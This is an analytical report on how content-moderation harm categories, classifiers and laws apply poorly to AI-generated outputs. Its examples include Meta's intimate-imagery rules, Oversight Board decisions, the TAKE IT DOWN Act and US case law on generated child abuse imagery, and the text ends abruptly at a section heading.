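# Why harm taxonomies designed for human-made content fail on model outputs

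## How harm categories work and how they came to be applied to AI models

A harm taxonomy is a list of defined categories of harmful content (hate speech, graphic violence, sexual material and so on) that a company uses to label, filter or remove items. Online platforms wrote these lists for things that people type, photograph and post. Developers of generative AI now apply the same categories, and sometimes the same software, to model outputs, which are the text, images, audio and video their models produce. This often works. When it fails, the cause tends to be an assumption about human-made content that the definition leaves unstated, such as that a person meant the words or that the woman in the picture exists.

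Trust and safety is the field of writing and enforcing rules on harmful content and conduct. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from responsible AI, which builds safeguards into a model during its development. Harm taxonomies began in trust and safety and later spread to responsible AI.

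### From a written rule to a removed post

Hate speech is a good example because platforms have worked on it for years and still find it hard. The process starts with a policy in ordinary prose. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the current rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids "direct attacks against people" on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, religion, disability or sexual orientation. It mostly does not cover attacks on concepts and institutions. The most severe tier covers comparisons of a group to vermin or bacteria, accusations of serious criminality, and slurs. A lower tier covers calls for exclusion and many kinds of insult. Exceptions allow a user to repeat a slur to condemn it, or to use it self-referentially, "where the speaker's intention is clear".

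Hundreds of people can't apply a loosely worded policy consistently, so a company turns it into a labelling guideline. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the scheme that OpenAI used, which divides hateful content into graded subcategories. H2 is a threat or a call for violence against a group, and H1 is a derogatory stereotype or support for a hateful statement. H0.a is a neutral mention of a group, and H0.b is hate speech in context, such as a quotation with commentary. Only H1 and H2 count as undesired. OpenAI held regular calibration sessions in which staff and annotators reviewed borderline cases and then tightened the wording.

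A category's meaning can change at this step. Perspective API, a free tool from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores the "toxicity" of comments. Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude or unreasonable and will probably drive others out of the conversation. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the annotation scheme let labellers mark a comment as toxic if it was rude *or* likely to drive people away, although the published definition requires both. The tool therefore learned a wider category than the one its users read about.

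The next step is to collect labelled examples. According to the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), trained moderators supply the most reliable labels. User reports are less reliable because users misunderstand the rules and sometimes report innocent people to harass them. Engineers then use the labelled examples to train a safety classifier, a model that scores how likely an item is to belong to one or more harm categories. Conventional training does not use the policy text. The classifier learns which wording goes with which labels, so it reflects other policy requirements, such as a clear intention to condemn, only to the extent that they correlate with wording.

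The classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, and somebody has to choose a threshold. In TSPA's illustration, a platform automatically removes posts that score above 0.99 and sends those between 0.8 and 0.99 to human reviewers. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the same split, in which one model predicts whether a post is hate speech and a separate system deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer, whose decision becomes new training data. Meta has since begun moving enforcement to more capable AI, but according to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the Community Standards, which are its written rules, are not changing as part of that shift.

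### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 posts, of which 100 are hate speech. A classifier flags 120 posts, and 80 of those really are hate speech. Its precision, the share of flagged items that belong in the category, is 80/120, or 0.67. Its recall, the share of the category that it caught, is 80/100, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

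Accuracy is nearly useless here. This classifier gets 99.4% of posts right, but one that flagged nothing would get 99%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their annotators, because the undesired categories were so rare. Hateful threats, for example, made up 0.017% of the user prompts they sampled. They used F1 instead, on samples chosen to contain likely violations.

F1 depends on how common harmful content is, so it can mislead when comparing a classifier's results on two kinds of content. If the same classifier runs on a stream with only 10 hateful posts in 10,000 and treats each kind of post exactly as before, it catches 8 of the 10 and still flags about 40 innocent posts. Precision drops to 0.17 and F1 to 0.28 solely because hate speech is rarer. A fall in F1 between human-made and AI-generated test sets can therefore come partly from the mix of items in each.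 Recall and the false-positive rate (the share of innocent items flagged) avoid this particular problem.

### How the categories reached generative models

Toxicity scoring was the first harm classification method to be applied to AI models. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 to score comments on newspaper sites and forums. Lucy Vasserman, who led its engineering, said in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* that the team had been "thinking about people talking to each other". Researchers then used Perspective to filter toxic text out of language models' training data and to grade the finished models. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark from the Allen Institute and the University of Washington, gives a model the openings of sentences and uses Perspective to score its completions. Vasserman called this the standard evaluation technique for toxicity in language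 models, and named Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among its users.

Hartmann and colleagues found that, of 223 papers that used Perspective, 29 filtered training data with it and 61 evaluated language models with it, together about two in five. Jigsaw will shut the tool down at the end of 2026. Perspective defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make someone leave a discussion. That definition fits these uses awkwardly, because a completion in a benchmark run is not part of a discussion that anyone could leave. The scores still have some value, since rudeness can drive away a chatbot's user and Vasserman saw the second use as extremely valuable, but a high score does not mean quite what the definition describes.

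Researchers have reused harm categories across different kinds of images and have also applied text definitions to images. OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL·E listed 11 kinds of forbidden picture, from hate and harassment to spam. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used those categories to test image classifiers on both generated pictures and ordinary images from the web. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) presents a Google framework for moderating image generators. Its definition of hateful content matches OpenAI's definition of hateful text almost word for word, with the same eight grounds of hatred in the same order. OpenAI's own moderation tool scores hate only in text, so an image without text gets a hate score of zero.

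A guardrail model is a safety classifier that checks what goes into or comes out of a generative model. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced one of the first guardrail models and argued against reusing platform tools for this job. It objected that Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI and Microsoft Azure did not separate risks posed by the user from risks posed by the AI agent, although users generally ask for information and agents supply it. The Llama Guard model therefore uses different instructions for prompts and responses.

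The service described in OpenAI's *Moderation* still does not fully separate the roles of user and model. It scores a user's input and the model's output in one request, under the same 13 categories. One of these, "self-harm/intent", covers content in which "the speaker" expresses an intention to self-harm. In a chatbot's reply, the speaker is the chatbot, but *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) classes the category as a description of the user's state. It classes others, such as hate/threatening and violence, as descriptions of the output.

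*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems that screen prompts and responses, using one taxonomy of 11 categories for both, but had to drop hate speech from the response side. Most of the hateful prompts were statements rather than requests, and models tended to affirm them "without contributing new harmful information", which left output filters little to detect. That is a sensible reason to leave a category out of a benchmark, but under the guideline of Markov and colleagues, support for a hateful statement is itself hate speech (subcategory H1). New information is a good measure of harm for a pathogen recipe but a poor one for an insult. The shared taxonomy caused no visible problems in the other ten categories, where the five leading systems caught between 94% and 96% of the harmful responses. However, the benchmark used clear-cut cases, where a definition is least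 likely to fail.

Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, argued that AI developers need not start from scratch after a decade of debate about platforms, but acknowledged that a model's output "is composed algorithmically". The lessons Gahntz listed, transparency about moderation and access for researchers, can apply to AI whether or not the harm categories do.

### The portability trap

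*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd et al., 2019), a paper on attempts to make machine learning fair, named this kind of borrowing before it happened to language models. It defines the portability trap as a failure to understand how a technical solution built for one social context may mislead, err or do harm in another. Programmers learn early to value reusable code, and machine learning sorts problems by type of task rather than social context, so the same method for yes-or-no classification looks equally suited to predicting loan defaults and criminal reoffending. Selbst and colleagues think this failure can occur even when a tool moves only from one court's jurisdiction to another.

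The name is useful as a warning, but it doesn't settle any particular case. Plenty of things transfer well. To show that a harm category fails on model outputs, one has to find the assumption that breaks, and the argument then runs as follows:

1. The category picks out items with some feature F.
2. F signals a harm H, or makes up that harm, because of some fact A about how people make content.
3. A does not hold for model outputs.
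4. So F no longer gives the same reason to treat an item as harmful.

This report calls A a background assumption. For hate speech, F might be a comparison of an ethnic group to rats, H the intimidation of the group's members, and A the assumption that somebody holds this view and is announcing it.

Both middle steps can be false. Step 3 fails when a person has a model write the comparison and then posts it, because someone is now announcing it and a platform can treat the post like any other. Step 2 fails if the comparison hurts its readers regardless of who or what wrote it. Sweeping claims that old categories don't work for AI, or that they still do, are usually made without checking these steps.

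### Assumptions that make the harm and assumptions that reveal it

There are two kinds of background assumptions. A constitutive assumption is part of why the content counts as harmful, so the reason for the category no longer applies without it. For example, the category of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which covers sexual or intimate images of a person made or shared without that person's consent, assumes that the person is real. If the person isn't real, there is no one whose consent is missing, though the image may still be objectionable for another reason.

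An evidential assumption only makes the harm easier to detect. Platforms find much terrorist propaganda by hashing, which means computing a digital fingerprint of a known item and comparing new uploads against it. Kelley and colleagues report that the shared database of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism held over 2.3 million such fingerprints in early 2024, covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts. This relies on the assumption that propaganda circulates in copies. If a group generates a new video for every upload, the fingerprints won't match any of them, even though the videos are still propaganda.

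One can tell the two apart by asking whether anything would still be wrong if the assumption were false and everything else stayed the same. If so, the assumption was evidential and the remedy is a better detector. Otherwise, no detector will help, and the policy's writers must find a new reason for the rule or drop it. People will disagree about some cases. For example, they were arguing long before AI about whether a speaker's intention is part of what makes hate speech harmful or only a clue to it. Platforms can also drop an assumption deliberately. Meta's rule against mocking the victims of hate crimes, for instance, applies "even if no real person is depicted in an image".

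### Three ways to fail

When a category meets a model output and something goes wrong, it helps to know at which link of the chain it went wrong.

Sometimes a harm category's definition is too unclear to apply to a model's output. For example, a chatbot in a role-play might write, in the first person, that it has been cutting itself again. OpenAI's self-harm/intent category requires a speaker who intends self-harm, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that speaker is the chatbot, its character or nobody. More training data won't resolve this, because the annotators labeling it would have no basis for choosing.

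In other cases the definition is clear enough, but the evidence needed to apply it does not exist. Meta's newer systems recognise impersonators partly from profile details and posting patterns. A paragraph in a chat window has no profile or posting history, so a rule that depends on them cannot be applied.

Sometimes the classifier is simply wrong. OpenAI warns that a model's refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it refuses to produce, even though the text alone shows that the refusal isn't hateful. Engineering can reduce such errors. An early version of the classifier built by Markov and colleagues rated the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. They reduced this bias, but did not eliminate it, by adding 69,000 artificial examples that paired the same negative templates with group names and with harmless objects. For hateful content, a summary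 measure of precision and recall across all thresholds rose from 0.417 to 0.551.

### Two kinds of shift

A fall in a classifier's accuracy when it moves from the kind of content it was trained on to another kind is a transfer failure. Statisticians describe the classifier's situation with a joint distribution over inputs x (the items) and labels y (hateful or not), which splits into two factors:

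p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

A change in inputs is a change in p(x), the distribution of content, but any given item would still deserve the label it had before. Markov and colleagues found that models trained on public datasets, mostly short texts from places like Wikipedia and Twitter, did badly on OpenAI's own traffic, where texts were much longer and often contained worked examples for the model to imitate. As part of their solution, they trained a second network, a critic, to distinguish the two sources. They penalised the classifier when the critic's average score for its internal representations differed between the sources, which pushed the classifier towards features common to both. Performance on OpenAI's traffic improved, even without labelled examples from it.

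When p(y | x), the link between inputs and labels, changes, the same content means something different. "I will kill you" is a threat when a stranger sends it and a line of dialogue when a chatbot writes it in a thriller for a novelist. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that their taxonomy labels the sentence as violence even though it may be unobjectionable in fiction. The critic can't correct this because its penalty compares only inputs, not labels. It can make the two sources look alike to the classifier while the old label, now wrong, carries over. Someone has to decide what the sentence means in the new setting and relabel it.

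Selbst and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They write that methods for adapting a model to a new domain treat context "merely as shifts in the joint distribution of features and labels", which they consider too limited to capture how much can change between social settings. The role-playing chatbot supports their objection. Both kinds of shift assume that every item has a correct label, old or new, so the formula can't be applied where the definition doesn't determine a label, y.

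## The assumption that a real person is depicted

Rules on intimate imagery, harassment and impersonation each protect a particular person, who could have consented and who can object or file a report. When the picture was a photograph, moderators could assume that the person in it existed, and they had to find out whether she had agreed to its circulation. With a generated picture, they first have to find out whether it depicts a real person.

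These harm categories depend on the image depicting a real person. A name in the caption or a complaint helps a platform recognise her, but is only evidence that she exists. Much of the trouble with generated images comes from platforms acting as if there were no victim when they merely have no evidence of one.

### What Meta's rules take as proof

The NCII rule in Meta's *Adult Sexual Exploitation* applies only when three conditions hold at once. The imagery must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person in it must be nude or "near nude", engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose, and the text now expressly includes AI-generated imagery here. There must also be a signal that she did not consent to the sharing. Meta accepts these:

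- a vengeful context, such as the caption, comments or page title
- an independent source, such as law enforcement records, media reports or a survivor's representatives
- a report from the person in the image, or from someone who shares that person's name

These signals work well when a celebrity's leaked photographs make the news or a woman's former partner writes a spiteful caption. But a private person whose image appears under a bland caption usually has to find and report it herself.

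Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* requires less. Its top tier protects everyone from "derogatory sexualized drawings or digitally created/altered content", whether or not anyone reports it. The rule already covered drawings in October 2021, before image generators were common, when Meta's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) extended it to public figures. It therefore never required a recording, although it does require a target. A lower tier covers "unwanted manipulated imagery", which need not be sexual, but Meta acts on it only if the target reports it.

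Meta's impersonation rule, *Authentic Identity Representation*, covers accounts and profiles that people create or use to deceive others. It relies on how an account presents itself, which helps little when someone uses an account in their own name to post a fabricated video of somebody else.

### The 2026 case

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, issues binding rulings on individual posts and non-binding policy recommendations. Its June 2026 decision *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* concerned an eight-second Instagram video of a woman adjusting a form-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's automated system flagged the video the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but did not prioritise it for human review. Two users reported it and one of them appealed, but the reports and the appeal were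 not prioritised for human review either. The user who appealed then told the Board that the video was AI-generated and impersonated a friend, who had closed her account, and that the poster was still making sexualised content from the friend's image.

After the Board raised the case, Meta's experts reviewed the video and left it up for adults only. Meta explained that they had no indication that the woman was "a real person", and that a report from her would have made the post a violation. Under the NCII rule, such a report thus shows both that the woman exists and that she objects. Without it, the eight-second video counts as lawful adult content.

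The Board objected that Meta had concluded the person depicted was not real solely because she had not reported the content. This slightly overstates Meta's position, since having no indication that someone is real differs from concluding that she isn't. But the difference did not help her, because Meta's rule produces the same outcome in both cases.

Meta's other policies did not fill the gap, partly because they define "near nude" more narrowly than the NCII rule does. All of them cover bodies partly visible through see-through clothing or behind objects and digital overlays, but only the NCII rule also covers lingerie and similar clothing in private settings.

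| Rule | Is the woman near nude? | Does Meta need a sign of missing consent? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCII | Yes | Yes | No sign, so no removal |
| Derogatory sexualised content | No | No | Not explicit enough |
| Adult nudity | No | No | Adults only |

The video was intimate enough to fall under the NCII rule, which requires proof that the person did not consent. The harassment rule requires no such proof, but the video was too mild for it to apply. Meta defended the difference by saying that NCII "typically involves real people captured in private or intimate settings", whereas derogatory sexualised images are a distinct abuse. That distinction was fair when NCII came from cameras and derogatory sexualised images came from image editors. But a generator can show a real person in a private-looking scene that never took place, and the result has features of both abuses.

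The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*, a comment from an association of trust and safety professionals, argues that Meta's idea of intimacy is too narrow. Its example is a fabricated picture of a woman without the hijab she normally wears. The same picture of an invented woman would be unremarkable, so whether this image is intimate depends on who it depicts.

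The Institute puts most of the blame on Meta's handling of reports. It says several users explicitly reported the video as AI-generated impersonation. According to the Board, however, the two users reported it for pornography, and the claim of impersonation appears in the appeal to the Board. If the Board is right, a reviewer who had opened those reports might have found nothing to suggest that the video depicted a real woman. That is a good argument for the recommendation to create a separate reporting category for AI-generated sexualised impersonation.

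### "Non-consensual by default"

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video, finding that it met all three conditions of the NCII rule. It held that AI-generated impersonation is non-consensual by default. The Integrity Institute wrote in its comment that with fabricated imagery, "no original moment exists at which consent could have been given", which supports this default. But people can still agree to the use of their likeness. The Institute cites OpenAI's video app Sora, where people record themselves and opt in before others may generate videos of them. Evidence of permission could therefore overturn the default.

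The private-setting requirement was harder to apply because a generated video is not filmed in any setting. The Board asked whether the scene *appeared* private and found that it did. The written requirement is now stricter. The version the Board quoted in 2024 required imagery to be non-commercial *or* produced in a private setting, and the current version requires both.

The Board's presumption settles whether the woman consented, but someone still has to establish that she is real. The Board asked Meta to add a signal for this, context showing that content is "AI-generated sexualized impersonation of real people", which reviewers would look for in captions, page titles and comments. If that context is missing and the poster has disclosed the use of AI, the Board accepts that the content may not depict a real person. But the poster controls both the caption and the disclosure, so an abuser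 could get a video of a real woman cleared by labelling it as AI and writing nothing about her.

Reports from people who know the woman depicted would catch some of these cases. The Board recommended that users be able to name "connected accounts", such as friends or relatives, who could report on their behalf. But the woman in this case no longer had an account, so she could not name anyone. Some Board members wanted Meta to consider reports from any account holder who recognises a person without an account, which fits the facts of this case better than the recommendation.

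### The two public figures of 2024

The Oversight Board's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) concerned two AI-generated nudes in which evidence of a real person was easy to find. One resembled an Indian public figure and appeared beside a similar picture of her in beachwear, probably the source. The other showed an American public figure being groped, and the caption named her. Both images broke Meta's harassment rule, which then banned "derogatory sexualized photoshop". Meta told the Board that this phrase meant sexualised manipulation the target would probably not want, so neither woman had to report anything.

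Meta said it had relied on media reports when it added the American image to its bank of digital fingerprints. It had no such reports about the Indian image and added it only after the Board asked why it was missing. The Board pointed out that private individuals can't count on news coverage.

The Board made four recommendations in 2024:

1. Move the ban on derogatory sexualised photoshop into the policy on sexual exploitation.
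2. Replace "derogatory" with "non-consensual".
3. Replace "photoshop" with a general term for manipulated media.
4. Treat AI generation or manipulation as a signal of missing consent, even if the image is commercial or the setting public.

In 2026 the Board repeated its call for the two changes of wording. It also repeated a call from a different case for Meta to show users content credentials, which are records of a file's origin. Meta considered the move between policies complete once it had added AI-generated imagery to the NCII rule in 2025, but the Board thought Meta had reframed the recommendation. The Board still preferred the broad consent signal of 2024, but asked for at least the narrower one, which is limited to impersonation of real people. Meta's current harassment rule no longer includes the word "photoshop" but keeps "derogatory".

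The adjective matters because "derogatory" raises a question about the poster's attitude. The user who posted the American image told the Board they wanted to entertain people, and research for the Board found that others post such images to build an audience or make money. The word "non-consensual" makes the rule depend on whether the person depicted consented, regardless of the poster's motive.

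### Meta's objection

Meta's main worry is that wider rules would remove images that consenting adults chose to share. It told the Board that it cannot reliably verify whether a friend who reports an image is acting for the person in it, so false claims could take down consensual content. It also keeps the baseline definition of near nudity narrow to avoid removing benign posts. Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), its reply to the Board, adds that the proposed consent signal is not "operationally feasible" within the NCII policy. For example, the person depicted might share an AI image of herself "in an affirming manner", and Meta thinks an age restriction would be enough in that case. As of September 2026, Meta was still assessing the feasibility of all three new recommendations.

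This objection partly holds against the 2024 signal, which would have counted AI generation alone against a sexualised image. The Board weighed a similar risk then, and decided against presuming that all intimate imagery is non-consensual because this would remove too much. The objection is weaker against the 2026 signal. A woman who posts an AI portrait of herself isn't being impersonated, so the signal doesn't apply to her, provided that Meta can tell who she is.

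The remaining dispute is over who should bear the burden when Meta can't tell. The Integrity Institute would put it on the poster: once a report alleges that an image shows a real person without consent, the poster would have to show permission, for instance by confirming that they are the person depicted. Meta leaves the burden with the victim. Neither Meta nor the Board says how often friends' reports are false, which is the figure that would help most. Without it, the Board's position seems better for sexualised impersonation, because restoring a wrongly removed video is much easier than reversing humiliation.

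Age restriction is a poor compromise. It protects young viewers from sexual material, but the woman objects to people looking at a sexualised version of her, and adults can still do that.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

American law has already moved some of that cost onto platforms. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime, under certain conditions, to publish intimate images of an identifiable person, and it requires platforms to remove them on request. It calls a synthetic image of this kind a "digital forgery" and defines it by three elements:

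1. It is an intimate visual depiction of an identifiable individual.
2. Somebody created it with software, AI or other technological means, which can include altering an authentic picture.
3. To a reasonable person viewing it as a whole, it is "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual".

An identifiable individual is someone who appears at least partly in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark, is displayed with it.

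The third element is an appearance test, which content meets if it looks like a real person or event, whether or not it records one. The Act has two offences against adults, one for authentic images and one for forgeries. For an authentic image, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew, or should have known, that the person depicted had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was obtained or created. That proof depends on facts about a real occasion. A forgery may not record any real occasion, so Congress instead required proof that it was published without the person's consent.

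The remaining elements are the same for both offences. The woman must not have voluntarily exposed, in a public or commercial setting, what is depicted. What is depicted must not be a matter of public concern, and publication must either cause harm or be intended to. The voluntary exposure element is odd when applied to a forgery, since the body shown may not be hers.

An appearance test also misses some harmful images. In 2024 the Oversight Board rejected warning labels because the harm "stems from the sharing and viewing of the image itself", and not only from deception. By that reasoning, a crude fake with a recognisable face can humiliate someone even if no viewer mistakes it for a photograph. Such an image falls outside the Act's definition of a digital forgery, but Meta's harassment rule, which applies even to drawings, can cover it.

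The removal duty may be wider than the criminal offence. Its text refers to any "intimate visual depiction" that a person says somebody published without her consent, and does not repeat the indistinguishability test. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), a legal critique, likewise describes the takedown system as potentially covering more content. Platforms have 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. According to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), enforcement began in May 2026, covers images "real or fake" and can bring penalties of $53,088 per violation.

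The Act lets an authorised person file the request for the victim, which bears on Meta's objection to third-party reports. The request needs a signature, contact details and a statement of good-faith belief that the image is non-consensual, and platforms that remove material in good faith are protected from liability. FTC guidance says the Act also protects people without an account. So in the United States, Meta must already handle requests from representatives, though the Act doesn't settle how to check their authority. The Act probably wouldn't have covered the Instagram video, which showed visible underwear, because it takes its definition of an intimate depiction from a 2022 law that centres on uncovered body parts and sexual conduct.

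Whether an image is authentic can still matter in a civil lawsuit. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery* notes that victims have had a federal right to sue over authentic images since 2022, but that it is unsettled whether this right covers digital forgeries. A victim may therefore need to know whether the image is authentic before she can tell whether she has a claim.

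### Hard cases

Existing rules work best when a real face is placed on a generated body. The victim is the person whose face is used, and the Board's 2024 decision treated the violation as the same whether the body was real or fictional. The rules give less protection to a person whose real body is shown with someone else's face. The decision cites a 2019 analysis of deepfake videos, which found that 96% were pornographic and that 99% of those mapped female celebrities' faces onto porn performers. A performer who agreed to appear in one film did not agree to this use, but Meta's NCII rule excludes commercial imagery. A birthmark might make her identifiable under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but her voluntary exposure in a commercial setting would probably defeat a prosecution on her behalf.

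Suppose instead that a model blends the faces of several women. If viewers recognise one of them, the harm to her is much the same as if the face were entirely hers. If they recognise nobody, the women may still resent the use of their photographs, but viewers are not looking at a sexualised version of anyone they could name. There is then no identifiable individual for the Act to protect and no target under Meta's rule. Extending the rules to cover this complaint would be difficult, because almost any generated face is partly derived from the many real ones in the model's training data. Intermediate cases are awkward because two women may each see themselves in the face and file a report. Meta's rule requires a report from "a person depicted" without specifying how close the likeness must be.

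An accidental lookalike's reputation can suffer as much as a deliberate target's, since her neighbours don't know how the image came about, even though nobody used her picture or meant to portray her. The Integrity Institute acknowledges that such cases exist and argues that they don't justify doing without a clear default rule. If she reports the image, her complaint can supply the missing signal under Meta's NCII rule, and a removal request under the Act requires only her good-faith belief. A criminal conviction would be harder to obtain, as the offence requires someone to *knowingly* publish a forgery of an identifiable individual. Meta's fear of false claims is also most reasonable here, because the woman in the picture may be a consenting adult who happens to resemble the person complaining, and both would be telling the truth.

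Dead people can't report images of themselves, and people disagree about whether the dead can be harmed, but a sexualised video of someone's late sister plainly hurts the family. Meta excludes people who died before 1900 from its harassment policy, which implies that it protects those who died later. For some kinds of harassment that otherwise depend on the target's own report, it accepts confirmation from an authorised representative of a target "alive or deceased". Its NCII rule has no equivalent wording, so relatives would have to rely on a vengeful caption, an independent source or a name they share with the dead person. The Act doesn't mention the dead, and it requires a removal request to state that the depicted individual "has a good faith belief" that the image is non-consensual, which is hard to certify when that individual has died.

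If the person depicted is wholly invented, the constitutive assumption is false, and the Integrity Institute would let creators depict fictional people without restriction. Meta nevertheless removes many such images under a different rule, *Adult Nudity and Sexual Activity*, which covers AI-generated nudity whether or not it looks like a real person, with allowances for art and medical content. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent "non-consensual or underage content". Meta removes nude images of invented people as a precaution to protect real people, because moderators often can't tell the two apart.

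That precaution applies only to nudity. For milder sexualised images like the Instagram video, Meta relies on signals that consent is missing, and there are none for either an invented woman or a private woman whom nobody has reported. Matching faces against a register of volunteers would separate some of these cases. The Oversight Board considered and rejected this in 2026 because of the risks of surveillance and bias in facial recognition. The Integrity Institute shares those concerns but thinks Meta could try it on a strictly opt-in basis. Even then, it would protect only people who had registered before anyone made a video of them.

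## The assumption that a real child was abused

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is imagery of the sexual abuse of children. The name implies that a real child was abused, which was usually a safe assumption when the picture came from a camera. An image generator can produce a realistic picture of abuse that never happened to a child who never existed, and people disagree about whether the result is CSAM. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports from American platforms, titled a 2024 statement "Generative AI CSAM is CSAM". American constitutional law treats such pictures differently from imagery of real abuse, for reasons that predate image generators.

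### The harm in production

The First Amendment protects most sexual speech but not obscenity. A work is obscene if, taken as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. CSAM law doesn't use this test. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) notes that a journalist's photograph documenting a soldier's crime against a child might have serious value and still be CSAM.

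In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court let states ban the material whether or not it is obscene. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Making the material involves abusing a child.
2. The result is a permanent record of the abuse, so circulating it harms the child again.
3. Selling it gives people a financial motive to make more.
4. Its value as speech is very small.
5. The state may therefore ban its production and sale without proving obscenity.

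Almost all of this is about how people make and trade the material rather than what a viewer sees. The Court used similar reasoning in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) to let states punish possession at home. It had held in *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) that people may keep obscene films in their own homes, but Georgia had been trying to protect the viewer's mind, whereas Ohio was trying to protect children by destroying a market.

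The American ban therefore depends on the assumption that a real child was abused. Congress tried to drop that assumption in 1996, when it extended the ban to any image that "is, or appears to be, of a minor" engaging in sexually explicit conduct. This appearance test covered young-looking adult actors as well as computer graphics. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) struck down the extension because wholly virtual imagery "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The Court also noted that *Ferber* had relied on such substitutes as a lawful alternative for artists with a reason to depict the subject. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, Justice Kennedy listed *Romeo and Juliet* and *Traffic* among the films that the law might have reached.

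### What fills the gap

Congress responded in 2003 with section 1466A of the federal criminal code, a statute against obscene depictions of minors. It covers drawings and expressly does not require that the minor exist. In *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to review a conviction under the statute for what they describe as a hand-drawn cartoon. Prosecutors have rarely used it. In December 2023, Pfefferkorn found 138 federal court decisions citing it, against 7,475 citing the main CSAM statute. She suggested that obscenity is harder to prove, but expected realistic generated images to revive the law if it became even harder to prove that a child is real.

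Altered images of identifiable children are a separate category. Federal law bans distributing them, and *Ashcroft* left that ban in place. Most federal appeals courts to consider the question have held that the First Amendment doesn't protect these images, because they damage a real child's reputation, privacy and emotional health even if nobody abused the child to make them. The Eighth Circuit disagrees when the image was made without abuse imagery, though it still upheld a distribution charge to protect the child depicted. The harm comes from being depicted, as with intimate images of adults. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025) would base the rule on human dignity, but that also requires a person whose dignity is at stake.

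In 2003, Congress also replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from" in the definition of child pornography. Pfefferkorn finds it hard to see a meaningful difference between the two phrases, and no court had ruled on the new wording when she wrote. Earlier computer graphics were probably too crude to meet the new standard.

### *United States v. Anderegg*

*United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) was the first case to raise a serious difficulty in applying the obscenity statute to generated images. Prosecutors allege that Anderegg used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, to make obscene images of children and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They concede that the images in the charges do not depict an actual child and cannot be linked to one. Anderegg was indicted on four counts, for production, distribution, transfer to a minor under 16, and possession. The trial court dismissed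 only the possession count, and on 25 August 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed.

The court reasoned that *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material at home, and that *Osborne* made an exception to protect real victims. The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, but the court replied that the film reels in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* concerned only pornography of adults, but the court read that decision as depending on where the material was, regardless of its contents.

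The holding applies only to the facts alleged against Anderegg, and the government had conceded that it would rely solely on possession at home for this count. The other three charges remain, so the ruling creates no right to produce or distribute such images. Its practical effect is limited because people who keep generated images at home have often made them too, which was much less common with film.

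| Image | Making or distributing it | Possessing it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a real child's abuse | Crime | Crime |
| Altered image of an identifiable child | Crime to distribute, or to make with intent to distribute | Not covered by the main CSAM statute if no abuse imagery went into it |
| Obscene image of an invented child | Crime | Protected in the Seventh Circuit on the facts of *Anderegg* |
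| Non-obscene image of an invented child | Probably protected under *Ashcroft* | Probably protected under *Ashcroft* |

Judge Lee wrote both the court's opinion and a concurrence, joined by Judge Kolar, that asks the Supreme Court for more guidance. In the concurrence, Lee quotes Justice Thomas, who wrote in 2002 that the government might one day have a compelling interest in regulating some lawful images if technology made it impossible to prove that other images showed real children. Lee wrote that some experts think that day may have come. Two commentators at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also want the Supreme Court to act. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, thinks the scale of AI imagery warrants reconsidering the rationales of *Ashcroft*, and Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age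 of GenAI*, calls on the Court to clarify the law.

### A ban by appearance

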